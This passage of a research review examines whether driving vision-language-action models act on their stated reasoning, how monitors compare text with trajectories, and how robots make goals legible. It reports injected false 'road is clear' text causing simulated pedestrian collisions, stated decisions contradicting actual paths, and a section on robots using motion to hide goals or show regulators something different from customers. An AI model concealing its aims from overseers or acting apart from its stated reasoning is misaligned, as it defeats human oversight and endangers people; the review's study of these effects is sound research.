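The open-loop scores compare a planner's proposed path with a human's, and a large enough error reduces the score for a whole scenario to zero. They don't measure how surprising PDM-Closed's driving would be, so its score of 42 doesn't mean that a forecaster would be right 42% of the time. A direct test would run PDM-Closed in closed loop and compare two forecasts of its driving, one from a network trained on human traffic and one from inverse planning with PDM-Closed's own cost function. If the second forecast were much better, developers could make cars easier to predict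 by publishing their cost functions, without making the cars drive more like people.

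## Driving models that state a decision before they steer

Some driving models write down their next maneuver before they make it. A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes in camera images, the car's recent motion and often a navigation command such as "turn left". It writes a short text about the scene and what the car should do, then outputs a trajectory, a series of points for the car to pass through over the next few seconds. If the text reads "slow down, because a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk", an overseer gets a forecast and a reason for it.

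Developers present stating the decision first as a safety feature. *dVLM-AD* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2025) says that language models make driving systems more interpretable and calls this essential for safe and reliable decisions. *Commit2Drive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, 2026) says that the text lets human drivers understand a model's decisions, but adds that the text and the trajectory often contradict each other.

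Ma and colleagues built a model that fills in a form with four fields: the objects in view, an explanation, the intended behavior and the trajectory. They used rules to turn each trajectory into a maneuver, then compared it with the intended behavior. The two matched 87.8% of the time on recorded city driving and 80.1% on a collection of rare situations. A model that writes its answer from left to right, trained on the same data, scored 85.5% and 72.8%. In one of its failures, the behavior field read "slow down", but the points of the trajectory were 1.2, 1.2, 2.2, 3.4 and 4.7 meters apart, so the car would have sped up.

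These percentages measure follow-through, the agreement between a stated plan and the action. They don't show whether the text influenced the trajectory, because the images can affect the trajectory directly. As with the routes in DRC's memory, testing for influence requires editing the text and seeing whether the trajectory changes.

### Editing the reasoning

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) did this with four models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. AutoVLA writes its trajectory as a continuation of its text. ORION compresses its reasoning into a single block of numbers, which a separate planner then uses. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5 write one sentence, and a second network then generates the trajectory from the language model's internal state.

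The researchers let each model write its reasoning, replaced the text with an edited version, and had the model generate a new trajectory from the same images. They made five kinds of edit:

- **Delete.** They removed the text.
- **Filler.** They replaced it with meaningless punctuation of the same length.
- **Swap.** They inserted the decision from another scene.
- **Mistake.** A language model rewrote the decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right".
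- **Negate.** They used a template to contradict the decision. "Stop for the pedestrian" became "the path is clear, so proceed".

A trajectory may shift a little after any change of wording, even one that keeps the meaning. To allow for this, Manalu and colleagues also gave each model a paraphrase of its own reasoning. If *D* is the average distance between matching points on two trajectories, the effect of an edit is

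$$\Delta = D(a_{\text{edited}}, a_{\text{original}}) - D(a_{\text{paraphrased}}, a_{\text{original}})$$

The effects below are in meters. A value near zero means the edit moved the path no more than a paraphrase did. For comparison, the path's movement was also measured with the cameras blanked. DriveLM and PhysicalAI-AV are sets of recorded driving scenes.

| Model and dataset | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate | Cameras blanked |
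|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 2.37 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.58 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 3.28 |

The presence of normal text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than its meaning did. Rewriting ORION's decision to be wrong had no more effect than paraphrasing it. Alpamayo-R1 responded to rewritten decisions but barely to swapped or negated ones. Only Alpamayo-1.5 responded clearly to all three changes of meaning, which moved its path 14% to 19% as far as blanking the cameras did. It has the same design as Alpamayo-R1 but had an extra round of reinforcement learning.

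Manalu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and action are weakly coupled. That seems right for AutoVLA and ORION, but blanking the cameras is a harsh standard for Alpamayo-1.5, because it removes almost all of the model's information about the road. Rewriting the decision moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path 2.1 meters farther than paraphrasing it did, which could put a car partly in the next lane. The measure also ignores direction, so if the decision was changed to "left" and the path moved right, the movement still counted as an effect.

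The researchers then changed the images and kept the text the same. They looked for scenes in which AutoVLA or one of the Alpamayo models had named a single removable object, such as a stopped truck, as the reason for its maneuver. They erased the object from every frame, along with its shadow and reflections, and ran the model again. This gave them 157 cases for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

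The new reasoning no longer cited the erased object, so the text did depend on the images. But the new trajectory didn't always match the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because a truck was blocking the left side of its lane. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because a vehicle was entering from the right, but its path stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues judged these matches by eye and did not count the mismatches, so we can't tell how common they are.

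### Agreement without influence

Manalu and colleagues also tested the models on unedited scenes. Whenever a model's text committed to moving left or right, they checked which side the trajectory ended on. AutoVLA followed its stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes (93%) on DriveLM and 66 of 74 (89%) on PhysicalAI-AV. Alpamayo-1.5 did so in 71 of 155 (46%) and Alpamayo-R1 in 59 of 121 (49%), no better than chance. ORION committed to a direction too rarely to calculate a meaningful rate.

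AutoVLA therefore had the best follow-through, although changing the meaning of its text had little effect on its path. This is possible because the text and the path can have a common cause. AutoVLA receives a driving instruction, and if the instruction is to turn left, the model may write "turn left" and steer left without using one to produce the other. Suppose that the text and the path each follow the instruction 95% of the time, independently of each other. With only two directions, they agree whenever both follow it or both depart from it:

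$$0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.905$$

The follow-through rate would be about 90% even if editing the text could not change the path. Similarly, the coding agent kept to most of its usual workflow after researchers removed the plan.

A forecast needs only agreement. If *R* is the stated direction and *A* the direction of the path, the forecaster wants *P*(*A* = left | *R* = left) to be high, whatever the reason. An auditor who wants to know whether the text explains the path has to compare what happens when someone sets the text to each direction:

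$$P(A=\text{left}\mid do(R=\text{left})) - P(A=\text{left}\mid do(R=\text{right}))$$

Here *do* means that the researcher writes the text instead of the model. In the example above, this difference is zero, so an auditor who corrected a false reason in the text would not fix the driving. Even the forecast could fail in new conditions if something affected the path but not the text.

Alpamayo may follow its stated decisions more often than these figures suggest. Manalu and colleagues measured left and right from the car's starting position, but on a bend to the right, a car can move left within its lane and still end up to the right of where it was initially heading. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) describes such a case. Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would nudge left around a trash bin. Its path ended 6.6 meters to the right of its initial heading, so a check of the endpoint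 alone would have counted the text as wrong. Relative to the curving lane, however, the car did move left, from 1.0 meter right of center to 0.5 meters left of it.

### Real influence can be dangerous

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found the same contrast between agreement and influence in CARLA, a driving simulator. It checked whether each model's text and commanded speed were compatible, for example whether the car was braking when the text told it to slow down. ORION's compatibility rate ranged from 74% to 100%, depending on the situation and the distance to the hazard. Alpamayo-1.5's rate was much lower in some situations, partly because its text kept calling for braking after the car had slowed to a crawl.

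They then took a text that ORION had written just before braking and inserted it at every step of a drive on an empty road. It shortened the planned path at 82% of steps, by an average of 0.44 meters over three seconds. The text's meaning did not cause this, because shuffling the words into nonsense had almost exactly the same effect, and repeating the single word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect. Of the texts the researchers wrote by hand, only an instruction to accelerate made ORION brake more than usual.

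Alpamayo-1.5 changed its planned path in the direction the text implied. On the empty road, a false text about a pedestrian shortened its two-second planned path by 0.35 meters, and one about a car ahead shortened it by 0.39 meters. An instruction to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08 meters. In a closed-loop test, where the shorter paths add up, a false text about a car left the vehicle 20 meters behind its normal position after 5.9 seconds.

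The same influence can cause a crash if the text is wrong. As Alpamayo-1.5 drove toward obstacles on a simulated road, Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly inserted the false statement that the road was clear. The car hit a pedestrian near the curb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three out of four. It always stopped for a car that filled the lane, and without the false text it stopped for every obstacle. NVIDIA trained the model on real roads, and the unfamiliar simulated images probably made it rely more on the text, so Nguyen and colleagues treat these effects as upper limits. False text is less dangerous with ORION, but ORION's reasoning is nearly useless as an explanation of its driving.

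### A conflicting result for Alpamayo-1.5

Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, found that the models' reasoning had no influence on their driving in one recorded scene, where a car accelerates through a green light. They replaced each model's reasoning with five different texts, which called for caution, an emergency stop, hard acceleration, a left turn or a right turn. They also hid the camera images, the record of the car's past motion, or both.

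None of the four models tested responded to the new reasoning while the cameras were on. OpenREAD, another driving model, began to respond once the cameras were off, and responded more when the researchers also hid its motion record. Two general-purpose models produced unusable paths without the cameras. Alpamayo-1.5 planned the same path for all five texts, whatever else the researchers hid.

The larger tests deserve more weight than a single scene. Manalu and colleagues used 349 real driving events in Alpamayo's native format, so unfamiliar images can't explain the influence they found. In the single scene, a green light and an open road also left little doubt about what to do, and Nguyen and colleagues had found that text matters less when the visual evidence is strong. But strong visual evidence can't explain why the text still had no effect on Alpamayo-1.5 after both its images and its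 motion record were removed, leaving almost no other input. Perhaps the replacement text never reached the network that generates the path.

In the rest of CausalDriveBench, which covers many more scenes, Chembu and colleagues asked 13 models 7,285 questions about which objects were affecting the car and what would happen if something changed. They found almost no correlation between the accuracy of a model's answers and the accuracy of its trajectories. The model with the best trajectories came seventh on the questions. So an auditor can't assume that a model that explains traffic well also drives well, or the reverse.

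### Checking the text against the path

A monitor can be useful even if the text does not influence the path. If a model produces the two separately and they disagree, at least one of them is probably wrong. Weak influence may even help, because an error in the text is then less likely to cause a matching error in the path.

Yu, Feng and Elbaum tested such monitors on 150 pairs of texts and trajectories from Alpamayo-1.5, which drove in simulations reconstructed from real trips. They first judged by hand whether each text was true to the scene, safe and logical. A third of the texts failed, mostly because the images didn't support a claim. In one, the model was keeping its distance from a vehicle "directly ahead" that was actually in the next lane. Of the 75 texts about staying in a lane, 61 were reliable, compared with only 16 of the 42 about changing lanes. The researchers chose scenes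 for variety, so these rates may not apply to ordinary driving.

They then took the 100 reliable texts and labeled each path by whether it carried out the stated maneuver. In 26 cases it did not. They compared three ways of detecting these mismatches automatically:

- **Matching labels.** A program turns the text and the path into standard maneuvers and compares them. Its F1 score was 0.38.
- **Judging the raw path.** An AI model reads the text and the coordinates of the path. Four different judges scored 0.56 to 0.62.
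- **Judging the path within its lane.** The judge also receives the car's position relative to the lane, calculated from a detailed map. The same four judges scored 0.65 to 0.82.

Information about the lane mattered more than the choice of judge. A small open model given this information scored 0.71, while the best judge without it scored 0.62. The best monitor overall caught 21 of the 26 mismatches and raised 4 false alarms on the other 74 pairs.

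Mismatched paths were also more often unsafe. Yu and colleagues judged 7 of the 26 mismatched paths unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 matched ones. The best monitor flagged all 7, but it also flagged 18 safe paths, so a car that braked at every alarm would usually be braking on a safe path. Two monitors that did not use the text, and instead checked for unusual images or close traffic, did worse, each catching at most 4 of the 9 unsafe paths.

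The lane-aware monitors flagged between 7 and 10 of 15 other unsafe paths, which the researchers picked from hazardous scenes. Five of the 15 paths followed their texts, so even a perfect check for mismatches would have missed them. The tests also left out the unreliable texts, which a monitor in a real car would have to handle. A path that follows a false text would pass.

### Training the path to obey the decision

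Developers can train a model to avoid mismatches between its stated decision and its planned trajectory, rather than look for them afterward. *Commit2Drive* builds on MindDrive, a model in which the stated decision selects one of seven candidate trajectories. On 86% of the frames that Zhang and colleagues examined, all seven candidates amounted to the same maneuver, so the selection usually made little difference. In one test drive, MindDrive's stated decision was repeatedly to maintain speed while its planned trajectory accelerated, and the car hit a pedestrian.

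Commit2Drive states one of four decisions, together with a target speed or stopping distance. A fixed rule determines which decision a trajectory carries out. If *v*₀ is the current speed and *v* the speed at the end of the planned path, both in meters per second, then

$$\Phi=\begin{cases}\text{stop} & \text{if } v<0.5\\ \text{slow down} & \text{if } v<v_0-1\\ \text{accelerate} & \text{if } v>v_0+1\\ \text{keep speed} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

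The program checks the cases from top to bottom. A path that takes the car from 8 to 4 meters per second counts as slowing down, so it contradicts any other stated decision.

A model trained only on ordinary recordings can learn to ignore its stated decision, because each scene shows only what the human driver did and the model can copy that path from the images. Zhang and colleagues therefore added versions of the same scene in which the car follows the driver's route but stops, slows, keeps its speed or accelerates. They left out versions that would cause a collision or break a traffic rule. Since the images are the same in every version, the model has to use the decision to determine which path to produce. When the researchers trained without these added versions, the decision and the planned path disagreed on 25.0% of frames, up from 2.0%.

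The tests used Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with 220 short routes in CARLA. The driving score is out of 100 and measures progress along the route, with deductions for traffic violations. The disagreement rates below come from the same ten routes for every model, while the driving scores come from all 220.

| Model | Decision differs from planned path | Decision differs from actual motion | Driving score | Routes completed |
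|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit2Drive | 1.8% | 52.4% | 78.50 | 55.91% |
| MindDrive | 80.1% | 80.2% | 73.24 | 46.59% |
| SimLingo | 59.6% | 19.4% | 85.07 | 67.27% |
| ORION | 29.4% (yielding only) | 73.3% (yielding only) | 75.40 | 49.55% |

ORION's decision covers only whether the car should yield, which is easier to match to a planned path. When Commit2Drive was tested on yielding alone, its decision differed from its planned path on 0.8% of frames. Over all the routes on which the researchers logged the other models, the decision disagreed with the planned path 83.5% of the time for MindDrive, 49.3% for SimLingo and 23.8% for ORION.

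Commit2Drive scored higher than MindDrive while following its stated decisions, but its lead may be smaller than the table suggests. MindDrive's developers reported a score of 78.04 and 55.09% of routes completed, and Zhang and colleagues got lower figures when they ran it themselves. SimLingo drove best, though it learned from a different dataset. The 1.8% disagreement was measured on an earlier version of Commit2Drive, before reinforcement learning raised its score from 76.50 to 78.50. That training changed how the model chooses decisions but not the part that turns them into paths, so the disagreement probably stayed low.

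Commit2Drive also passes the causal test that AutoVLA and ORION fail. When Zhang and colleagues forced a different decision on recorded scenes, its planned path followed the new decision on at least 99% of frames for each of the four decisions. MindDrive's path did so on 27% to 30% of frames. SimLingo's path followed outside instructions 94% to 100% of the time, but it followed the model's own commentary 32% of the time when they rewrote that commentary.

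Commit2Drive does less well when its stated decisions are compared with the car's actual motion. Like MuZero, it plans again at every step, so the car often does something else within the next 2.5 seconds. SimLingo's commentary is much more useful for forecasting, even though it usually contradicts the model's own plan. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.64 between the stated decision and the actual motion for SimLingo, 0.18 for Commit2Drive and 0.03 for MindDrive.

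The constraint is also learned, so it isn't guaranteed to hold. Training penalizes paths that violate the decision, but nothing stops the car from following one. Because Φ is a simple rule, a program could check every path and reject any that broke it. Zhang and colleagues point out that such violations are detectable, but they did not use a check in their tests. They did let handwritten rules replace the model's decision when there was a red light or an imminent collision. The path then matched the decision on 7,372 of 7,375 steps, but the driving score on the ten routes fell from 53.09 to 51.57.

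Commit2Drive lets an auditor separate a bad decision from bad execution, but only for speed, because the route comes from the navigation command. A statement such as "slow down to 4 meters per second" also doesn't include a reason. But before it decides, the model receives a written list of what its cameras have detected, including traffic lights and nearby vehicles. An auditor could delete the red light from that list and see whether the model still chose to stop.

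## What people can anticipate from a robot's motion

A pedestrian can't read a driving model's written decision and can only see how the car moves. Someone who shares a kitchen or hallway with a robot also has to forecast its actions from its motion, much as a self-driving car forecasts the vehicles around it. The robot can make this easier if its planner can calculate what an observer would infer from a path, because the planner can then search for the path that makes the robot's goal clearest.

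### Two kinds of clear motion

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguish predictable motion from legible motion, which people often treat as the same. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal expects. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, illustrate the difference with handwriting. Friends who open someone's diary expect the owner's usual scrawl, so the scrawl is predictable, but it may still be hard to read.

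The most predictable path ξ to a goal *G* is the one that maximizes *P*(ξ | *G*), the probability an observer assigns to the path given the goal. Dragan and her colleagues assume that observers expect efficient movement, so this probability falls exponentially as the path's cost rises. The most predictable path is therefore the one with the lowest cost.

Legibility reverses the inference and concerns *P*(*G* | ξ so far), which should rise early. By Bayes' rule, this probability depends on how well the movement fits the true goal and how badly it fits the others. If *G*\* is the true goal and *T* the time the movement takes, the legibility score is

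$$\text{Legibility}(\xi)=\frac{\int_0^T P(G^{*}\mid \xi_{0\to t})\,f(t)\,dt}{\int_0^T f(t)\,dt}$$

Here ξ₀→ₜ is the part of the path the observer has seen by time *t*, and *f*(*t*) is a weight, such as *T* − *t*, that makes early moments count more. A score of 1 would mean the observer was certain of the goal from the start.

### Reaching for one of two cups

Suppose a robot's hand starts at (0, 0), with one cup at (−1, 4) and another at (1, 4). The robot wants the left cup. An observer initially considers both cups equally likely and expects the robot to take a short path. The observer therefore weights each cup by exp(−5 × remaining distance), which is the inverse planning used for the braking car, with β = 5. The distance already covered and the distance from the start to the cup are the same for both cups, so they cancel.

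If the hand moves straight toward the left cup, it soon reaches (−0.25, 1). It is then 3.09 from the left cup and 3.25 from the right one, so

$$P(\text{left})=\frac{e^{-5\times 3.09}}{e^{-5\times 3.09}+e^{-5\times 3.25}}\approx 0.69$$

Suppose the hand instead swerves to (−1, 1) and then goes straight up. At the bend it is 3.00 from the left cup and 3.61 from the right one, and the probability that it is reaching for the left cup is about 0.95.

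| Height reached | P(left), straight path | P(left), swerving path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 69% | 95% |
| 2 | 90% | 98% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 99.8% |

A simple version of the legibility score, with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 for the four heights, is 0.69 for the straight path and 0.78 for the swerve. The swerve is less predictable because it is 7% longer, at 4.41 instead of 4.12. An observer who knows that the robot's goal is the left cup would consider the swerve about a quarter as likely as the straight path, because exp(−5 × 0.29) is 0.23.

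The two properties don't always conflict. If a third cup stood between the other two, the most legible path to it would be straight, since a swerve to either side would suggest a different cup.

### Whether people see the difference

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the theory on 432 people recruited online. They made videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human arm, each moving toward one of two objects that stood close together. In one version the path was direct, and in the other it was exaggerated to one side. Some participants knew the goal, imagined the path they expected, and rated from 1 to 7 how well the video matched it. Others didn't know the goal and stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew it.

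The direct path matched expectations better by an average of 0.8 points. The exaggerated path was easier to read, scoring 6.75 against 5.73 on a measure that combined speed with correctness. Random guessing would average 2.5 on that measure. Both differences were statistically significant, but each explained only about 2% of the variation in responses.

The predictability result did not hold for HERB, because people found its direct path no more expected than the exaggerated one. Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach for the object, and got five different answers. One person thought its big hand would have to avoid knocking over the other object. Another expected it to move one joint at a time, and a third thought it would grasp the bottle from above. Their expectations did not match the cost function that the theory attributed to them. Dragan and Srinivasa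 count the human arm as support for the theory, but they report a p-value of 0.28 for it, which would not be significant and may be a misprint.

A robot can also exaggerate too much. In some scenes, the legibility score keeps rising as the path bends further away from the other goal, so a planner that maximizes it will keep exaggerating. Dragan and Srinivasa put an upper limit on the path's cost and tested seven limits with the moving dot, using responses from 297 people. Legibility improved up to a limit of 40 and then leveled off. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a path. Compared with those who saw the path with a limit of 40, those who saw the one with a limit of 320 were less confident, less often right, and more likely to think the dot was heading for neither goal. The legibility formula doesn't include that possibility, because it divides all the probability among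 the listed goals.

*Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) tested motion in a physical task where people had to coordinate with the robot, which people who only watch videos don't have to do. It compared legible motion, predictable motion, and motion planned only to reach the goal and avoid collisions. Collaboration was more fluent with legible motion than with predictable motion. The third kind could disrupt coordination, which made the work less efficient and gave people a worse impression of it.

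Later researchers proposed other legibility scores. In *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022) checked ten of them against human guesses. They designed eight reaching movements by hand, without using any of the scores, and showed them to 640 people, pausing a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. Most of the scores had a correlation of only about 0.5 with how often people guessed the goal correctly. Scores taken from reinforcement learning had a negative correlation, because they penalize long paths, while people guess better the more of a path they have seen. The one score that did much better used people's guesses as an input.

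In a second test, 102 people watched two simulated movements from one of three angles. The angle affected how often they guessed correctly, but eight of the ten scores don't account for it. Dragan and her colleagues' original score ranked the two movements in the wrong order. Two movements are too few to discredit that score, but a person standing to one side may not understand a robot that optimizes such a score.

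### Passing a robot in a hallway

A person walking toward a robot usually cares less about its destination than about which side it will pass on. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) tested signals of both in a hallway 2 meters wide. Each of the 45 participants met five versions of a wheeled robot. In each trial, participants walked back and forth six times to put stickers on easels at the two ends of the hallway, while the robot came the other way at 0.33 meters per second.

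One version signaled which end of the hallway it was heading for. Another signaled a passing side that the researchers had chosen at random. A third adapted to the person by predicting which side they would take and signaling the opposite side. A fourth, called Social Momentum, also adapted to the person, by detecting which way the robot and the person were beginning to turn around each other and reinforcing that turn. The fifth gave no signal.

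| What the robot signaled | Competence rating (1–9) | Time to spare | Robot's share of the avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side, Social Momentum | 5.75 | 1.63 s | 23% |
| Side, opposite the person's predicted one | 5.66 | 1.16 s | 19% |
| Side, chosen at random | 5.05 | 1.22 s | 18% |
| Nothing | 5.05 | 0.28 s | 14% |
| End of the hallway | 4.62 | 0.08 s | 9% |

The time to spare shows how early the person and the robot settled on a way past each other. At each moment, Goyal and colleagues calculated how close the two would come if both kept their current velocity. They then found when this predicted distance rose to at least 0.8 meters and stayed there, and measured the time from then until the two were actually closest.

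The robot did worst on all three measures when its motion signaled which end of the hallway it was heading for. Legible motion helps only if it reveals something the observer needs to know, and a person who sees a robot coming down a hallway already knows which end it is heading for. Signaling the end also kept the robot on a narrow path down the middle, and participants complained that it ignored where they were.

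The adaptive versions also got out of people's way more, so their good results don't come from clear signaling alone. The version with a random side is a better test of signaling. It passed people on the customary side only about half the time, compared with 76% for the version with no signal, yet it gave them almost a second more to spare. But participants didn't rate it as more competent, and they gave similar answers for all five versions when asked whether they could quickly tell where the robot was going. Goyal and colleagues chose the time measure only after finding this, so the time result should be tested in a new experiment.

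In a second study, another 45 people walked the same hallway while listening to a recorded passage and answering questions about it on a phone. They walked more slowly, at 0.96 meters per second instead of 1.11. Time to spare was 2.35 seconds with Social Momentum, 1.78 seconds with the other adaptive version and 0.81 seconds without a signal. People also changed speed less abruptly beside Social Momentum than beside the version without a signal. Goyal and colleagues had expected legible motion to help distracted people more than attentive ones, but found no evidence that it did. Distracted people still benefited, even though they no longer rated the versions differently.

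### Motion compared with words and lights

A robot can also signal its next move. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) showed 210 people short videos of Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot. The videos showed Spot at a crosswalk, turning, passing a pedestrian or starting to move. Each person watched ten of the 78 videos and guessed the robot's next action from six options, including "other". Within each situation, the robot's route stayed the same and only its signals changed.

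| Signal | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| Body movement, such as leaning into a turn or crouching to yield | 44% |
| Lights | 58% |
| Spoken phrase | 82% |
| Written phrase | 88% |

Without a signal, people did no better than chance among the six options, but their average confidence was 4.7 out of 7. Body movement tripled their accuracy, but their confidence fell to 4.2. Their confidence was therefore a poor guide to how well they understood the robot. Adding a second signal to speech or text didn't improve accuracy.

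Speech and text led, unsurprisingly, because phrases such as "turning left" state the answer. But a robot's words, like a driving model's, may not match what it does next, whereas a robot that has begun to lean or swerve has already started to act. Cohen and colleagues designed the body movements by hand instead of optimizing them for legibility, so better ones might narrow the gap. Speech and text would be harder to follow on a sidewalk, where there is traffic noise and some people see the robot from other angles or can't read the language.

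### Forecasting failure and stepping in

A person who supervises a robot has to forecast whether it is about to make a mistake. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found no significant evidence that legible motion helps with this, although it ought to let the supervisor see earlier that the robot is heading for the wrong place.

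In their experiment, 60 people each watched a robot arm try to put 64 colored shapes into matching holes, and could push the arm to correct it. For half of them the robot was reliable and was set to succeed in 75% of trials. For the others it was set to succeed in only 25%. Within each half, ten people saw legible motion, ten saw predictable motion, and ten saw motion that began by heading for the wrong hole. Participants believed the robot was learning from their corrections, but it was following paths fixed in advance.

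Legibility had no significant effect on how many failures people missed or how many unnecessary corrections they made. The robot's record mattered more. Unexpectedly, people missed 11% of the unreliable robot's failures but only 3% of the reliable robot's, and they corrected 10% of the reliable robot's successes but only 2% of the unreliable robot's. Over 64 trials, that is about five missed failures with the unreliable robot and five unnecessary corrections with the reliable one. Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect more of a robot that usually succeeds and step in at the first sign of trouble, while they give a poor one the benefit of the doubt.

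People may have had little use for the earlier information. With legible motion, they let the reliable robot complete an average of 84% of its path before correcting it, and the unreliable robot 96%. In half of the planned failures, the robot was going to put the shape down near the correct hole rather than in a wrong one, and a path designed to distinguish one hole from another may not reveal that mistake. With only ten people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit.

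People who pushed the robot harder or longer when correcting it generally guided it more precisely. When the robot was unreliable, this link was significantly weaker if its motion was legible than if it was predictable. A robot that learns from corrections and treats a strong push as a precise one would therefore learn less accurately if it were unreliable and moved legibly.

### Legibility as an extra objective

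All five robots in the hallway used the same planner. Twenty times a second, it simulated 250 possible paths over the next three seconds, predicted where the person would be, and chose its motion by comparing costs. In the terms used here, every version was an explicit planning agent, including the one that left people 0.28 seconds to spare. What changed was the cost that the planner minimized:

$$J = a_F J_F + a_L J_L$$

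The functional cost *J*_F covers safety, efficiency and obstacles. The legibility cost *J*_L falls as the observer's estimated probability of the robot's true intention rises, and the two weights determine how much each cost counts. Without *J*_L, the planner would not choose a longer path just to make the robot's intention clearer to the observer. The efficient path will still be legible if it happens to rule out every other goal, but as the two cups show, it can easily fail to do so.

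Making a robot's goal clear from its motion can conflict with other things people want. In one of Dragan and Srinivasa's simulations, the path that showed the robot's goal most clearly passed closer to an obstacle than an observer would expect. They also had to compute the cost of the best route to every goal from each point along the path, which is easy in an empty space but hard for an arm with many joints in a cluttered room.

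Replanning causes a different problem. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) points out that a robot can make its goal clear and still startle people by abruptly changing its route, and argues that a single unexplained lunge may outweigh many normal movements. MuZero searches again at every step, which would be a drawback in a robot that people work beside unless something penalized sudden changes of plan.

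A robot doesn't need a search procedure to move legibly. In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) used diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into something like their training examples through many small corrections. They generated a varied set of curved paths and ranked them by how clearly the early part of each showed its goal. They trained one model to produce a path at any requested level of legibility, from −1 (most ambiguous) through 0 (predictable) to 1 (most legible). A second model turns the path into robot actions, and neither model compares imagined futures before the robot acts.

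In simulated tasks with two blocks, the robot always reached the correct one. For one of the targets, it scored 1.96 at its most legible setting on a measure of how far the path stays from the wrong block, compared with 1.54 for an ordinary diffusion policy and 2.02 for the best training path. A learned policy can therefore optimize a legibility score. Shi and colleagues did not test whether people found the paths easier to read, and the comparison by Wallkotter and colleagues is a reason to do so.

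Both kinds of robot need a model of what people expect, and HERB's five observers expected five different things. Pagliarani and colleagues propose learning these expectations from data. People would first demonstrate the motion they think a robot should make, which gives a probability *p*_D for each path. The robot would then adjust these probabilities according to how often people let such a path continue without stepping in:

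$$p(\xi\mid G)\;\propto\;p_D(\xi\mid G)\;P(\text{no intervention}\mid \xi, G)$$

Wang and colleagues found that people interrupted the reliable robot's successful movements about five times as often as the unreliable robot's, which suggests that whether people intervene depends partly on the robot's record. A robot that learned its model of human expectations while it was still unreliable might conclude that people expected movements they were only tolerating. Its designers would have to account for its past performance in the estimate, or collect new data as it improved.

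### Using motion to hide a goal

A planner can lower the probability that an observer assigns to a robot's true goal as easily as raise it. The abstract of *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) lists deception among the extensions of the same theory. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) likewise points out that a model of what people believe about a robot can help it conceal its goals from them or mislead them. The book also covers plans that are clear to one observer and obscure to another. A security robot might use such a plan to inform its operator without informing an intruder, but a robot could equally use one to hide from a regulator what it shows its customers.

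In the two-cup example, the hand can conceal its goal with little extra distance. If it goes straight up the middle to (0, 3) and only then turns toward the left cup, the observer gives that cup a probability of 50% for most of the way. The path is 4.41 long, the same as the legible swerve. Misleading the observer takes more distance. If the hand first moves to (1, 1), the observer gives the left cup a probability of only 5%, but the whole path is 22% longer than the straight one.

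Deceptive motion works only on an observer who takes the robot's motion at face value. If an observer thinks the robot is equally likely to swerve toward its goal or away from it, they learn nothing about the goal from a swerve, and their estimate stays at 50%. Deception by some robots could therefore make honest, legible motion less useful for all robots.

An overseer who can read the robot's goal or planned path can compare it with what the motion suggests, which a bystander cannot do. This comparison is possible because the planner must represent its real goal in order to hide it. If the planner has a written cost function, an auditor can also check whether the legibility term rewards clarity or ambiguity. Shi and colleagues' policy takes the desired level of legibility as an input, which a developer could log. If a policy had instead learned to move ambiguously because doing so earned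 more reward, there would be no such setting to check, and the auditor would have to find the behavior by testing what people infer from the robot's movements.

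## What planning architectures cost and gain in capability

Building an agent to make readable plans affects how quickly it learns, how fast it acts and how well it performs. In Sokoban, the most obvious drawback is longer training. Chung and colleagues trained each agent in their 2024 comparison on a single A100, a data-center graphics processor. For 25 million steps of play, MuZero took about 7 days, Thinker 3, DRC 2 and IMPALA 1. The true gap is probably wider, because DRC and IMPALA shared the processor with world models they never used.

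Thinker solved the most levels, as it had in the 2023 tests. But both comparisons gave the agents the same number of training steps, not the same computing time. In the three days that Thinker takes to train for 25 million steps, DRC could train for about 37 million and IMPALA for 75 million.

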